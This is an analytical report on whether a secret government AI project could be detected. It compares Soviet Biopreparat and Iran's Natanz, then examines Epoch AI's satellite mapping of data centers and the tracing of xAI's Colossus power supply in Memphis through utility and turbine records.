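In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons. In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders set up and funded Biopreparat to make such weapons. Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, calls it the state pharmaceutical agency and says its primary function was to make weapons from dangerous germs. He writes in *Biohazard* that it was the hub of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, and that the ministries of defense, health and agriculture, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB all took part.

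Estimates of Biopreparat's size depend on whom they include. A 2001 Guardian obituary of one of its scientists mentions several thousand scientists and technicians in the secret laboratories. Counts that include the factories and the military's own institutes run to tens of thousands. Either number would have been difficult to hide if the staff had needed to disappear, as many American physicists did during the Second World War. Biopreparat's staff did not need to, because they worked at institutes and factories with civilian names and an ordinary reason to employ microbiologists.

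The equipment also fitted the cover. Growing bacteria takes steel tanks, filters and drying machines, whether for a vaccine or a bomb. A visitor who saw the machines, or a supplier who sold them, would have learned only that the plant grew microbes in quantity. The convention also permits research on protection against germ weapons, so if somebody discovered that an institute worked with plague, Soviet officials could say that it was developing a vaccine. Some of the work was in fact defensive, or simply public health. The Soviet network of anti-plague institutes helped both the offensive and defensive sides of the weapons program while it dealt with real disease.

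### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. A military biological weapons facility stood just upwind of the neighborhood where people fell ill. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The CIA blamed weapons research, according to The Spectator (1993), but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock, and people do catch it from infected animals. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present the meat theory to American colleagues.

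An anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory is evidence of a leak, but it wasn't conclusive because natural outbreaks also occur in sheep country. The form of the disease and the location of the victims would have helped distinguish a leak from contaminated meat. People who eat contaminated meat develop anthrax of the gut or skin, while people who inhale spores develop it in the chest. Meat would also have spread cases among the homes of everyone who bought it, while a leak would have infected people along a line downwind. The Soviet authorities controlled both kinds of evidence. The KGB seized hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples, and in 1993 they published findings that pointed to inhaled spores. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the meat explanation plausible, led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992. From interviews with survivors and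 families, the team found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on a single day.

Better evidence in 1979 would still have exposed only part of the program. The Sverdlovsk laboratory belonged to the army, so a confirmed leak there would have proved that the army handled anthrax, perhaps in violation of the treaty, but it would not have led anyone to a vaccine institute in Leningrad.

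### What Pasechnik changed

Vladimir Pasechnik ran such an institute, one of Biopreparat's four major research centers according to the University of Maryland (2013). In late October 1989, while on a trip abroad, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. British intelligence officers flew him to England and questioned him for several years. He described the laboratories' organization and their work on genetically engineered germs, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

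Western governments had suspected a Soviet weapons program since the 1970s but had not understood its size. The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) credits Pasechnik with revealing its "colossal scale" to the West for the first time. The civilian institutes, which had seemed peripheral to a suspicious military program, turned out to be its center. Pasechnik could change the assessment so much because he had directed one of the institutes. He knew what it did and how it fitted with the others, which analysts could not have worked out from the outside of the buildings.

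Even so, Soviet leaders kept concealing the program. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher challenged Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and documents in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) record Soviet leaders debating how to keep it hidden. American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, and their hosts maintained that the work was defensive. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account, according to Saxon's *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (2001). Boris Yeltsin's government acknowledged the program in 1992.

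The public learned of both programs much later than the British and American governments did. *The Spectator* claimed in January 1993 to be the first British publication to print Pasechnik's name, more than three years after he defected. American officials also kept quiet about Natanz while they watched it. A journalist cannot assume that a government will announce a rival's secret project after discovering it, because the government may want to protect its source or avoid embarrassing a leader it is negotiating with.

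### Counting the delays

The length of each delay depends on whether the count starts with a building or with a program.

| What stayed secret | Start | Public exposure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Natanz plant | 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | About 1 to 2 years |
| Iran's centrifuge program | 1985 | August 2002 | About 17 years |
| Biopreparat | 1973 or 1974 | 1992 | About 18 or 19 years |

Biopreparat had run for 15 or 16 years when Pasechnik told the British about it. Natanz was discovered early only if the delay is counted from the start of excavation. By the time it was discovered, Iran had been working on enrichment for about 17 years, in offices, laboratories and a workshop in Tehran, and Western agencies seem to have known about only some of that work. Counted from the start of each program, the two delays were almost the same. The part of Iran's program that was discovered quickly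 was the one that needed a large construction site.

Detection delays that were tolerable for nuclear inspectors could be too long for AI. Natanz was still years from full operation when it was exposed, so governments had time to react. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, the estimate Scher and Thiergart use, a secret AI project that stayed hidden for two years would by then be able to do about nine times as much with the same chips.

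### Which is the closer analogy for a data center

Biopreparat is a closer comparison to a secret AGI project than Natanz, at least for hiding what a site is for. Vaccine plants and germ weapons plants used the same equipment, and data centers look alike whatever models they train. Officials at a Soviet institute or a data center could truthfully describe some of the work to visitors. Natanz had features that a commercial site would lack, above all its buried halls. A government hiding an AI project inside the data center industry has no reason to build anything so unusual, and it may not need to build at all if it can rent capacity from a commercial cloud company.

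Computing produces no fallout, and it leaves no particles at an AI site for inspectors to collect with swabs, as they did in Iran. That leaves human sources, and Pasechnik's example is mixed. He settled the question of Biopreparat's purpose almost at once, but thousands of his colleagues had kept the secret for a decade and a half in a country where talking to foreigners was dangerous.

Large AI data centers use far more electricity than Natanz or Biopreparat's laboratories, which could run on the same sort of supply as any factory. If Natanz's centrifuges needed 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a reasonable guess for simple machines, the planned 250,000 SWU a year would take an average of about 3 MW. Even at three times that rate, the plant would have drawn less than 10 MW, while a site with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 130 MW. An AI site of that size could not be hidden as easily as Iran's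 workshop in Tehran.

Biopreparat's main secret was its biological weapons work, since anyone could know that the Soviet Union had a pharmaceutical agency with institutes and factories. High power consumption can likewise show that a large facility exists, but not what it is for. It is more useful when a civilian explanation would have to account for the amount of power used. A commercial data center of 130 MW should have customers, revenue or a well-known product, and a reporter who finds a site with none of these has better evidence than a suspicious-looking roof. A technology company that serves millions of users and also does secret work for a government would easily pass this test.

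Natanz is the better guide to what a government might do after others discover its secret project. Iran kept the large plant, called it civilian, and worked on a smaller one inside a mountain. A government building AGI could likewise acknowledge a national computing center while hiding a few 6 MW sites like those Scher and Thiergart describe.

### Does newer technology favor hiders or seekers?

David Allison and Stephen Herzog, two nuclear policy scholars, built a model of this contest for nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, give the hiders' technology a score P and the seekers' technology a score D. Hiders gain from AI that can replace scarce weapons experts and from 3D printing of centrifuge parts. Seekers gain from daily satellite images, heat sensors and software that finds odd patterns in trade records. The gap P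 − D determines the chance of catching a secret program:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

The chance is a little better than even when the scores are equal, and it never falls below 10%. P starts at 20 and D at 50, because the authors think that seekers are ahead today. P then rises along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, on the argument that commercial demand improves general-purpose tools steadily. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade their detection after a crisis. After the discovery of Iraq's nuclear program in 1991, for example, the IAEA gained wider inspection powers in countries that agreed to them. The ordinary path for D has gains of 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, and a crash program would add 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and make detection respond more sharply to the gap. States attempt a secret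 bomb at a rate of 0.05 a year, which is 0.5 attempts per decade. The results are the expected number of attempts that escape detection in ten years:

| Initial doubling time of hiders' technology | Ordinary detection upgrades | Crash program |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

On the ordinary path, hiders evade detection in about a third of attempts if their tools improve slowly and in four-fifths if they improve very fast. The crash program nearly eliminates the risk in the slow case but barely reduces it in the fast one. The risk grows further if states become bolder as the gap widens, reaching 1.44 undetected attempts in the fast case without a crash program.

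Allison and Herzog say that the model is a way to structure thinking, not a prediction, and its starting scores come from judgment. Hiders can reach 120 points, but seekers stop at 59, or at 82 with the crash program, so hiders must eventually win. Under the model's equations, hiders in the slow case with the crash program catch up with seekers about four months after the ten-year window closes. The starting gap is also generous to seekers. With hiders 30 points behind, the formula makes detection almost certain, which is hard to reconcile with an enrichment program that Iran kept largely hidden for 17 years.

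The paper checks its rate of attempts against four secret nuclear programs that came to light after 1991, but excludes two because they began before then. The count can include only programs that have been discovered. If a nuclear equivalent of Biopreparat is still running undetected, it is missing from the data, and the true rate of attempts is higher than the rate used in the model.

The model assumes steady commercial progress and only occasional government upgrades, which seems to fit AI. But it fits less well for a project that aims to lead the world, because that project still has to collect chips and power on a scale that seekers can look for.

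## Epoch AI's map of data centers: reading computing power from satellite images

A project that wants to lead the world in AI needs somewhere to put its chips, and the research group Epoch AI keeps a public map of where companies put theirs. The map began in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 sites in the United States, which held about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A year later, according to Epoch AI, the map had 99 sites, some of them abroad, with a combined facility power of 20.4 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Without going inside, the researchers estimate each site's power, computing capacity in H100e, cost and the dates on which its buildings start to run.

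### Finding a site

The search usually begins with published information. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other people's databases and social media posts as starting points. For example, *The New York Times* alerted the researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They knew only the county, so they looked through free images of it for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings there, and found that they matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

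Searching for one data center sometimes reveals others. While looking for part of Prometheus, a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same park.

Permits can add details that satellite images don't show. Almost every data center has diesel generators in case the main power fails, and because diesel engines pollute, the owner normally needs an air quality permit. In the United States, these permits are often online. They list the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than they would need to keep everything running. Permits also describe plans, which can change. In other countries and some American counties,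 permits may not be online.

### What a satellite can see

AI data centers stand out because of their heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so liquid carries it out of the building to equipment that releases it. Cooling towers release it by evaporating water, while air-cooled chillers blow air over coils of refrigerant and use much less water.

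The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author had worked on Epoch's map, describes how to recognize this equipment and the structures around it. The table combines its guidance with Epoch's. In the table, resolution means the width of ground one pixel covers.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | What can mislead |
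|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing, new roofs | Bare earth, then large pale rectangles | 10 m | Any big building project looks the same |
| Data hall | Very large building with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm | Warehouses, though these have trucks at loading bays |
| Substation | Gray lot with steel frames and transformers | 50 cm | Often indoors in China and in hot, dry countries |
| Backup generators | Rows of thin rectangles without fans | 50 cm | Storage containers |
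| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 cm | Other kinds of cooler with big fans |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or finer | Water-cooled chillers usually sit indoors |

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent, sharp image of one site can cost several thousand dollars. At $15 per square kilometer, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost about $144 million. Researchers therefore buy sharp images of places they already suspect and use free ones elsewhere.

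Satellite images usually reveal more about a data center during construction than after it is finished. The Federation of American Scientists lists the usual order of work as site clearing, layout of the halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of power and cooling equipment, and commissioning. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand, which helps analysts estimate how many there will be. Once a site is running, little changes outside except the cars in the parking lot. Image companies keep archives, so an analyst who learns of a site late can often find earlier images of its foundations.

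Unlike ordinary satellite cameras, radar satellites can work at night and through clouds, because they send out their own pulses and record the echoes. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026), writing about the study of nuclear weapons, explains that the satellite gathers echoes from many points along its path, and software combines them into one detailed picture. Analysts can also compare two radar images taken from the same path on different dates to find ground that has shifted very slightly, such as a dirt road that heavy vehicles have used, even if the road looks the same in both images. That could reveal traffic to a site that seemed idle. But the Federation of American Scientists lists radar as a subject for further research on data centers, so its value for this purpose is mostly a guess.

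Heat images are also becoming sharper. The company SatVu has photographed a Bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters, clearly enough to show where heat was escaping. A mine in Rockdale draws about 700 megawatts (MW), according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Such an image can indicate that a building is using a lot of power, but not whether it is running AI or mining Bitcoin, so a government could claim that a secret AI site was a cryptocurrency mine.

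### From fans to chips

Epoch's estimate of computing power is a chain of four calculations:

cooling capacity = number of cooling units × capacity per unit

IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

H100e = number of chips × peak performance per chip / peak performance of an H100

IT power is the electricity that the computers and their network can draw. To estimate it, the researchers infer the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers, using specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then divide the cooling capacity by an overhead factor, because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lights. Epoch assumes that the peak ratio of facility power to IT power, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon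 and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip draws, including its share of the server and network. Images do not show the type of chip, so if nobody has disclosed it, Epoch looks at which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips.

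Epoch checked its cooling calculation against a permit for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model calculates a capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

That is excellent agreement, but it confirms only the cooling estimate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each finished building there at 79 MW, well under half of 210.5 MW, and does not explain the gap. Spare towers might account for some of it. An analyst who had only the tower count and divided the cooling capacity by a modest overhead would have overestimated the site's IT power by a factor of two or more.

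Fan speed is another source of error. A cooling tower removes more heat when its fans run faster, and a photograph does not show how fast the owner means to run them. Judging by product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice Epoch AI's estimate. But in the two cases where the researchers obtained the true capacity, the estimate was almost exactly right, and elsewhere the model's power estimates were between 77% and 118% of the best available figures. The researchers expect 80% of their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

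These checks are not fully independent because Epoch adjusted the model to fit the reference data after initially finding larger errors. The method also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was far too high for a building of that size. A smaller error would have been harder to catch because the result might have looked plausible.

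### Abilene, from the outside

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, is one of the best-documented sites on the map. The construction company Crusoe built its eight buildings, and the cloud company Oracle owns the chips. Satellite images show rows of 24-fan chillers beside the buildings. Epoch has six estimates of one building's facility power, including estimates based on the chillers and the chips, and they range from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch settled on 147 MW, or about 1,180 MW for all eight buildings. The database gives 824 MW of IT power, which implies a PUE of about 1.4.

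Crusoe disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). That makes 400,000 chips in total. Each has about 2.5 times the peak performance of an H100, so together they equal about a million H100e. The database lists 1,019,000.

The builder of a secret site would not help analysts estimate its computing power. The next table starts with the Abilene figures and removes the other evidence until only the cooling is left. The last row allows for chips ranging from the Huawei chips at a Chinese site on the map, which provide about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, to the Blackwells at Abilene, which provide about 1,240.

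| What the observer has | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| Cooling and chip type, error of 1.4 times | 590 to 1,150 MW | 0.73 to 1.43 million |
| Cooling and chip type, error of 2 times | 410 to 1,650 MW | 0.5 to 2.0 million |
| Cooling alone, error of 2 times | 410 to 1,650 MW | 0.2 to 2.0 million |

The last row is an extreme case because nobody would expect to find Huawei chips in Texas, but a site in China could hold either Huawei chips or smuggled Nvidia ones. Computing power also depends on the age of the chips. Epoch estimates that the three finished buildings in Omaha each use the same power, but the one from April 2024 has 40,000 H100e and the one from mid-2026 has 111,000.

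Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold each year, so an error of a factor of two equals about five months of growth, and the tenfold range in the last row equals about 17 months. An outsider could therefore tell from an image whether a state had the hardware to compete with the leading companies, but not whether it was slightly ahead of them or slightly behind. The hardware also sets only an upper limit on training compute, because data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity, and a government could devote all of it to something other than training.

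Other analysts have reached different results for the same sites. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center model, ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, fourth, while Epoch's timeline had it as the first to reach 1 GW, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Epoch's estimates for xAI's Colossus in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the site's published capacity was 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

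### Ajman: announcements against images

In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced that it had broken ground on an AI data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 planned halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with dated images of the site.

The opening claim was true. A free Sentinel-2 image from October 14, the day before the announcement, showed the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground. A sharper image from November showed that the strip was the start of a road.

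A later claim fits the images less well. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and much bare ground. That image alone might leave some doubt, since it was taken 18 days before the report. However, in late August the eastern end of the building still had exposed foundations and no steel above them. The study allows that Khazna might have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The schedule also slipped. Khazna had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected the first phase in December 2026. The original promise of 15 months was optimistic, since data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

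Epoch has forecast some milestones too early, even with satellite images. In November 2025 it expected Meta's Prometheus to pass 1 GW of facility power in May 2026. At the end of November 2026 its database listed the site at 676 MW of IT power, or between 810 and 950 MW of facility power at the PUE values Epoch usually uses.

In Ajman, the images were better evidence of progress than the company's press releases, but they did not reveal the project. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced yards with vehicles and some white storage units, near a power station and a housing development. Nobody could have known from that image that a data center was coming. For a secret project, it would be useful to compare the images with the cover story. If a government described a building as a warehouse and rows of chillers then appeared there, outsiders would have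 good reason to doubt the description.

### Can anyone hide a gigawatt?

Epoch AI argues that nobody can hide the largest sites. Cooling equipment has to be outdoors because it releases heat into the air, and a gigawatt site needs so much of it that it shows up in satellite images. Thousands of people from many companies build such a site (Abilene had about 3,000 workers in July 2025), and it is hard to vet them all. Epoch concludes that the common comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project is "somewhat inapt", since a project this big would be much harder to keep secret.

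Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, were more skeptical in late 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from them. The Federation accepts that the images cannot show chips, but replies that analysts can still use them to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

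Epoch argues convincingly that the existence of a gigawatt site is hard to hide. Heim and Pilz object that it is hard to tell what is inside. Epoch's checks suggest that they were too pessimistic about estimating power, at least for sites with visible cooling. Their case is stronger for chips, since Epoch takes the chip type from company disclosures and from its data on who owns which chips. Both sources depend on companies buying openly. If a state bought through front companies, its purchases would not appear in the ownership data, and an analyst would have to guess the chip type.

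The images reveal even less about who uses the chips. The database lists Google as the owner of the Omaha site and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as the user, but marks the user as speculative. AI companies rent much of their computing power, and the arrangement at a particular site is often secret, as Epoch AI acknowledges. In this respect the Manhattan Project comparison is better than Epoch AI suggests, since the army hid the purpose of Oak Ridge even from people who lived nearby.

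### Smaller sites and deliberate hiding

Epoch is less confident about small sites than about gigawatt ones. It says that many data centers under 100 MW go unnoticed, and that together they could add up to a significant amount of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists limits its advice to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities or industrial parks and have none of the usual features.

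More computing power also fits under the 100 MW threshold every year as chips improve. The newest building in Omaha has 111,000 H100e on 79 MW of IT power, or roughly 95 MW with cooling. The computing power of 100,000 H100s, which needs 130 MW with 2023 chips, would now fit into one building that might escape notice. Scher and Thiergart's 6 MW sites are far below the threshold.

Some large buildings have no obvious cooling either. Amazon's standard data center design shows no fans from above, yet a building of this design can hold tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model and expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power. A data center can also avoid outdoor fans by releasing its hot water into a river. This harms wildlife and US law restricts it, but a government that wanted secrecy might exempt itself. The warm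 water could still show up in a thermal image. A state might also build underground, at much greater expense.

Covering a site can make it easier to find. In 2021, researchers discovered that China was building about 320 new missile silos in its northern deserts. The first clue was a short clip on Chinese state television, which Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used to locate a missile training area. The silos under construction there had inflatable domes over them, like those that cover tennis courts in winter, to keep off the weather and block the view from space. Nothing else in the desert looked like these domes, and within a month Korda and other researchers had used them to find three more silo fields.

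A state could also try to deceive the software that analyzes images. Researchers have designed patterns that cause object-recognition programs to miss or mislabel things a person would recognize at once. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) covers threats to AI analysis of satellite images and cites experiments with physical camouflage of this kind. Painting such a pattern on a roof would do little against Epoch, whose researchers look at the images themselves. It would matter more to anyone using software to search a whole country for unknown data centers. The Federation of American Scientists considers this kind of automatic detection mostly conceptual so far, partly because data centers are hard to tell from other industrial buildings.

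### Half the world's AI computing, and one site in Inner Mongolia

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The September estimate was 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most mapped sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. To reduce this imbalance, Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

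Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and maps the largest sites first, so the missing half is not evidence of secrecy. Subtracting the mapped sites from the total would not reveal a secret project either. About 20 million H100e of AI chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A project with 100,000 H100e would be half a percent of that, and the uncertainty in Epoch's coverage is about a hundred times as large as such a project.

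Epoch AI's map also covers a site in China, which is a harder test. *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by the technology company Huawei. Crews began clearing land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The researchers judged that one building was running by June 2025 because the images showed colored smears on some of its cooling fans. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so only moving blades leave a smear. In March 2026 the researchers saw water vapor above that building's towers. Another building had towers by then but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. They counted it as unfinished until May, when its fans also showed smears and cars were parked in front.

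By August the campus had an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e, about a twentieth of the computing power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site on the map. The H100e estimate depends on Epoch's assumption that the chips are Huawei's own Ascend models. With the Nvidia chips used at Abilene, the same 170 MW would support about 210,000 H100e.

Epoch based much of its estimate on published reports and notices rather than satellite images. It expected one building to open in December, based on a local government notice about a completion filing plus three months for installing servers. For another, it multiplied the building's reported capacity of 100,000 AI chips by the area's reported occupancy rate of about 76%. Chinese officials were not trying to hide the site. In *A glimpse of Horinger data center cluster in N China* (2023), the state newspaper Global Times published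 a photograph from inside the wider cluster and promoted its room for about 950,000 servers. Because the site was publicized, Epoch's work there shows little about what outsiders could learn about a Chinese site that its owners wanted to hide.

### Sites that nobody announced

Most of the sites on the map were public knowledge before Epoch studied them, so its accuracy figures describe how well it measures data centers it already knows about, not how many it misses. Measuring that would require a list of secret data centers to check against the map. The list of known secret nuclear programs has the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists says it may not be possible to identify even very large data centers without knowing where to look.

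The discoveries in the Ohio business park and in Mississippi are mildly encouraging, because in both cases the researchers recognized a data center without being told its exact location. But they were searching a small area for a familiar design. A secret government site could be anywhere in a large country, and it might not look like Amazon's buildings.

China's silos offer a better model for such a search. Researchers learned what to look for from one lucky clue and then found the rest quickly. Data centers are less suited to this method because chillers, generators and a substation are normal equipment at hundreds of commercial sites, whereas the domes had no ordinary use in the desert. A search for that equipment would mostly turn up companies that weren't hiding, and researchers would have to check who owned each building and who its customers were.

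A map of known sites would shorten that work, because researchers could set aside every data center whose owner and user they had already identified. It would not help them find a government project inside a company's data center. If officials took over two halls at a site like Abilene, the site would stay on the map under the company's name, and its cooling fans would look the same in satellite images.

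## xAI's Colossus in Memphis: what electricity use gives away

Analysts can roughly estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment. Delivering or generating electricity also creates paperwork. In Memphis, Tennessee, residents, reporters and lawyers used that paperwork and some photographs to work out the power supply of Colossus, the supercomputer on which Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok. xAI had put the site together in a few months.

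The Greater Memphis Chamber publicly announced Colossus on June 5, 2024, after months of closed-door talks between xAI and local officials, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. (The center, a nonprofit law group, later sued xAI on behalf of the NAACP, so it has a side in the dispute.) Community leaders and several city council members told NPR (2024) that they first heard of the project the night before the announcement or on the day itself. The mayor, the chamber and the utilities already knew. A developer has to tell the power company about its project even if it doesn't tell the city council.

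### What the utility published

xAI moved into a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had left. The nearest substation could give it 8 MW, according to Enlit World. The city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), raised that to 50 MW over the summer. Its chief executive told the city council that the upgrade would cost $760,000 and that the company planned another substation of 150 MW, as the television station WREG reported. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* adds $1.7 million of work on a 161-kilovolt line, up to a million gallons of water a day, and a 16-inch gas main.

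Like wartime Oak Ridge, MLGW gets its electricity from the TVA, whose board must approve any industrial load above 100 MW. The board approved 150 MW for xAI at a public meeting in November 2024 (Saad 2024, *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*). Local groups had already objected in writing. *Memphis Coalition Comments to TVA re Request to Serve xAI* (2024) cites the utility's slides for the council, compares 150 MW to the use of 100,000 homes, and notes that xAI would become MLGW's largest electricity customer. At 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 chip, including cooling, 150 MW would run about 115,000 chips. xAI's first installation had 100,000, so an outsider could have estimated its size well using only the utility's papers.

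The papers also helped people read the satellite images. In July 2024 MLGW labeled two substations and their capacities on a Google Earth image of the site. The Federation of American Scientists later found a third in newer images, about the same size as the 150 MW one, and inferred that it had about the same capacity. MLGW (2025) supports this inference, reporting that by May 2025 the site was drawing 8 MW through the old substation and 142 MW through a new one, and that MLGW was building another to supply 150 MW more. The inference worked because MLGW had already labeled a similar substation next door, which an analyst studying an unfamiliar country would not have to go on.

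According to MLGW's update, the utility and the TVA require an engineering study, at the customer's expense, for any new load of 5 MW or more. Even the 6 MW sites that Scher and Thiergart imagine a state scattering around the country would each need a study if they were in Memphis. The utility's engineers would then know about them, although nobody would have to publish the study.

### Thirty-five turbines

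MLGW's figures covered only power from the grid. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ran temporary generators while it waited for its first substation. MLGW says it has no authority over power that customers generate on their own land. Residents noticed gas turbines on the site in the summer of 2024. On August 1 the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the Shelby County Health Department for any air permits, and the department found none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

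On April 9, 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published photographs of 35 turbines at xAI's Memphis site, taken from a plane flown by the conservation group SouthWings. The turbines had a combined capacity of 422 MW, about the same as a TVA gas power plant in nearby Brownsville, according to the center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. Days later, Memphis mayor Paul Young said that only 15 were on and that the company was storing the others. The center sent up another plane with a thermal camera, which showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat, according to Kerr (2025), in *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*.

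A turbine stays warm for some time after it stops, so one hot turbine would prove little. Thirty-three hot turbines at once are much harder to explain unless most were running. xAI's side did not dispute the total. A consultant quoted by the blogger Willison (2025) told a webinar that the 35 turbines needed no permits because temporary sources may stay for up to 364 days.

It is less clear how much electricity the turbines made. Each could produce 12 MW on average, so 15 could supply about 180 MW and 33 about 400 MW. By the Federation's count the site had 200,000 chips, which would need about 260 MW at 1.3 kilowatts each. If the new substation was already working on April 24, when the thermal pictures were taken, the grid could supply 150 MW and the turbines only had to supply the other 110 MW or so. In that case, xAI may have been running many turbines at low output to keep a reserve. If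 the substation was not yet working, 15 turbines could not have carried the full load. MLGW's update is dated May 5, so it doesn't settle whether the substation was working on April 24. An analyst who added the turbines' 422 MW to the grid's 150 MW would have got 572 MW, more than twice what the chips needed.

The Federation's study says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but this seems to be a mistake. The county had no permits on file that August, and Kerr reports that both the county and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they had issued none. The county held that temporary turbines did not need permits, but the EPA said in January 2026 that they did. By then the county had approved 15 turbines, and xAI had removed the extra ones after the NAACP gave formal notice that it intended to sue. The Federation counted 12 turbines in a satellite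 image from October 2025.

### The second site, across the state line

xAI's next data center, Colossus 2, gave observers more warning. In May 2025 MLGW disclosed that it had discussed supplying anything from 260 MW to 1.1 gigawatts there. The same month, documents obtained by the law center showed that the company was considering 40 to 90 turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025). Reporters from *The Daily Memphian* watched workers go back and forth between the new building and a disused power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, for more than two months, as 512 Pixels' *xAI Gathering Turbines for Second Memphis Site, One Mile Outside of City* recounts. They suspected that the plant would power the data center. In July an xAI affiliate bought it.

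Neighbors began to complain about the noise in November 2025. The NAACP's lawsuit dates the first turbines to some time after August 1, so they may have run for up to three months before anyone outside noticed. In January 2026 a thermal camera on a drone showed more than a dozen running, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. The most complete count came from emails between xAI's consultants and Mississippi regulators. Reuters obtained the emails, which listed 59 turbines, 57 of them in Southaven, according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*.

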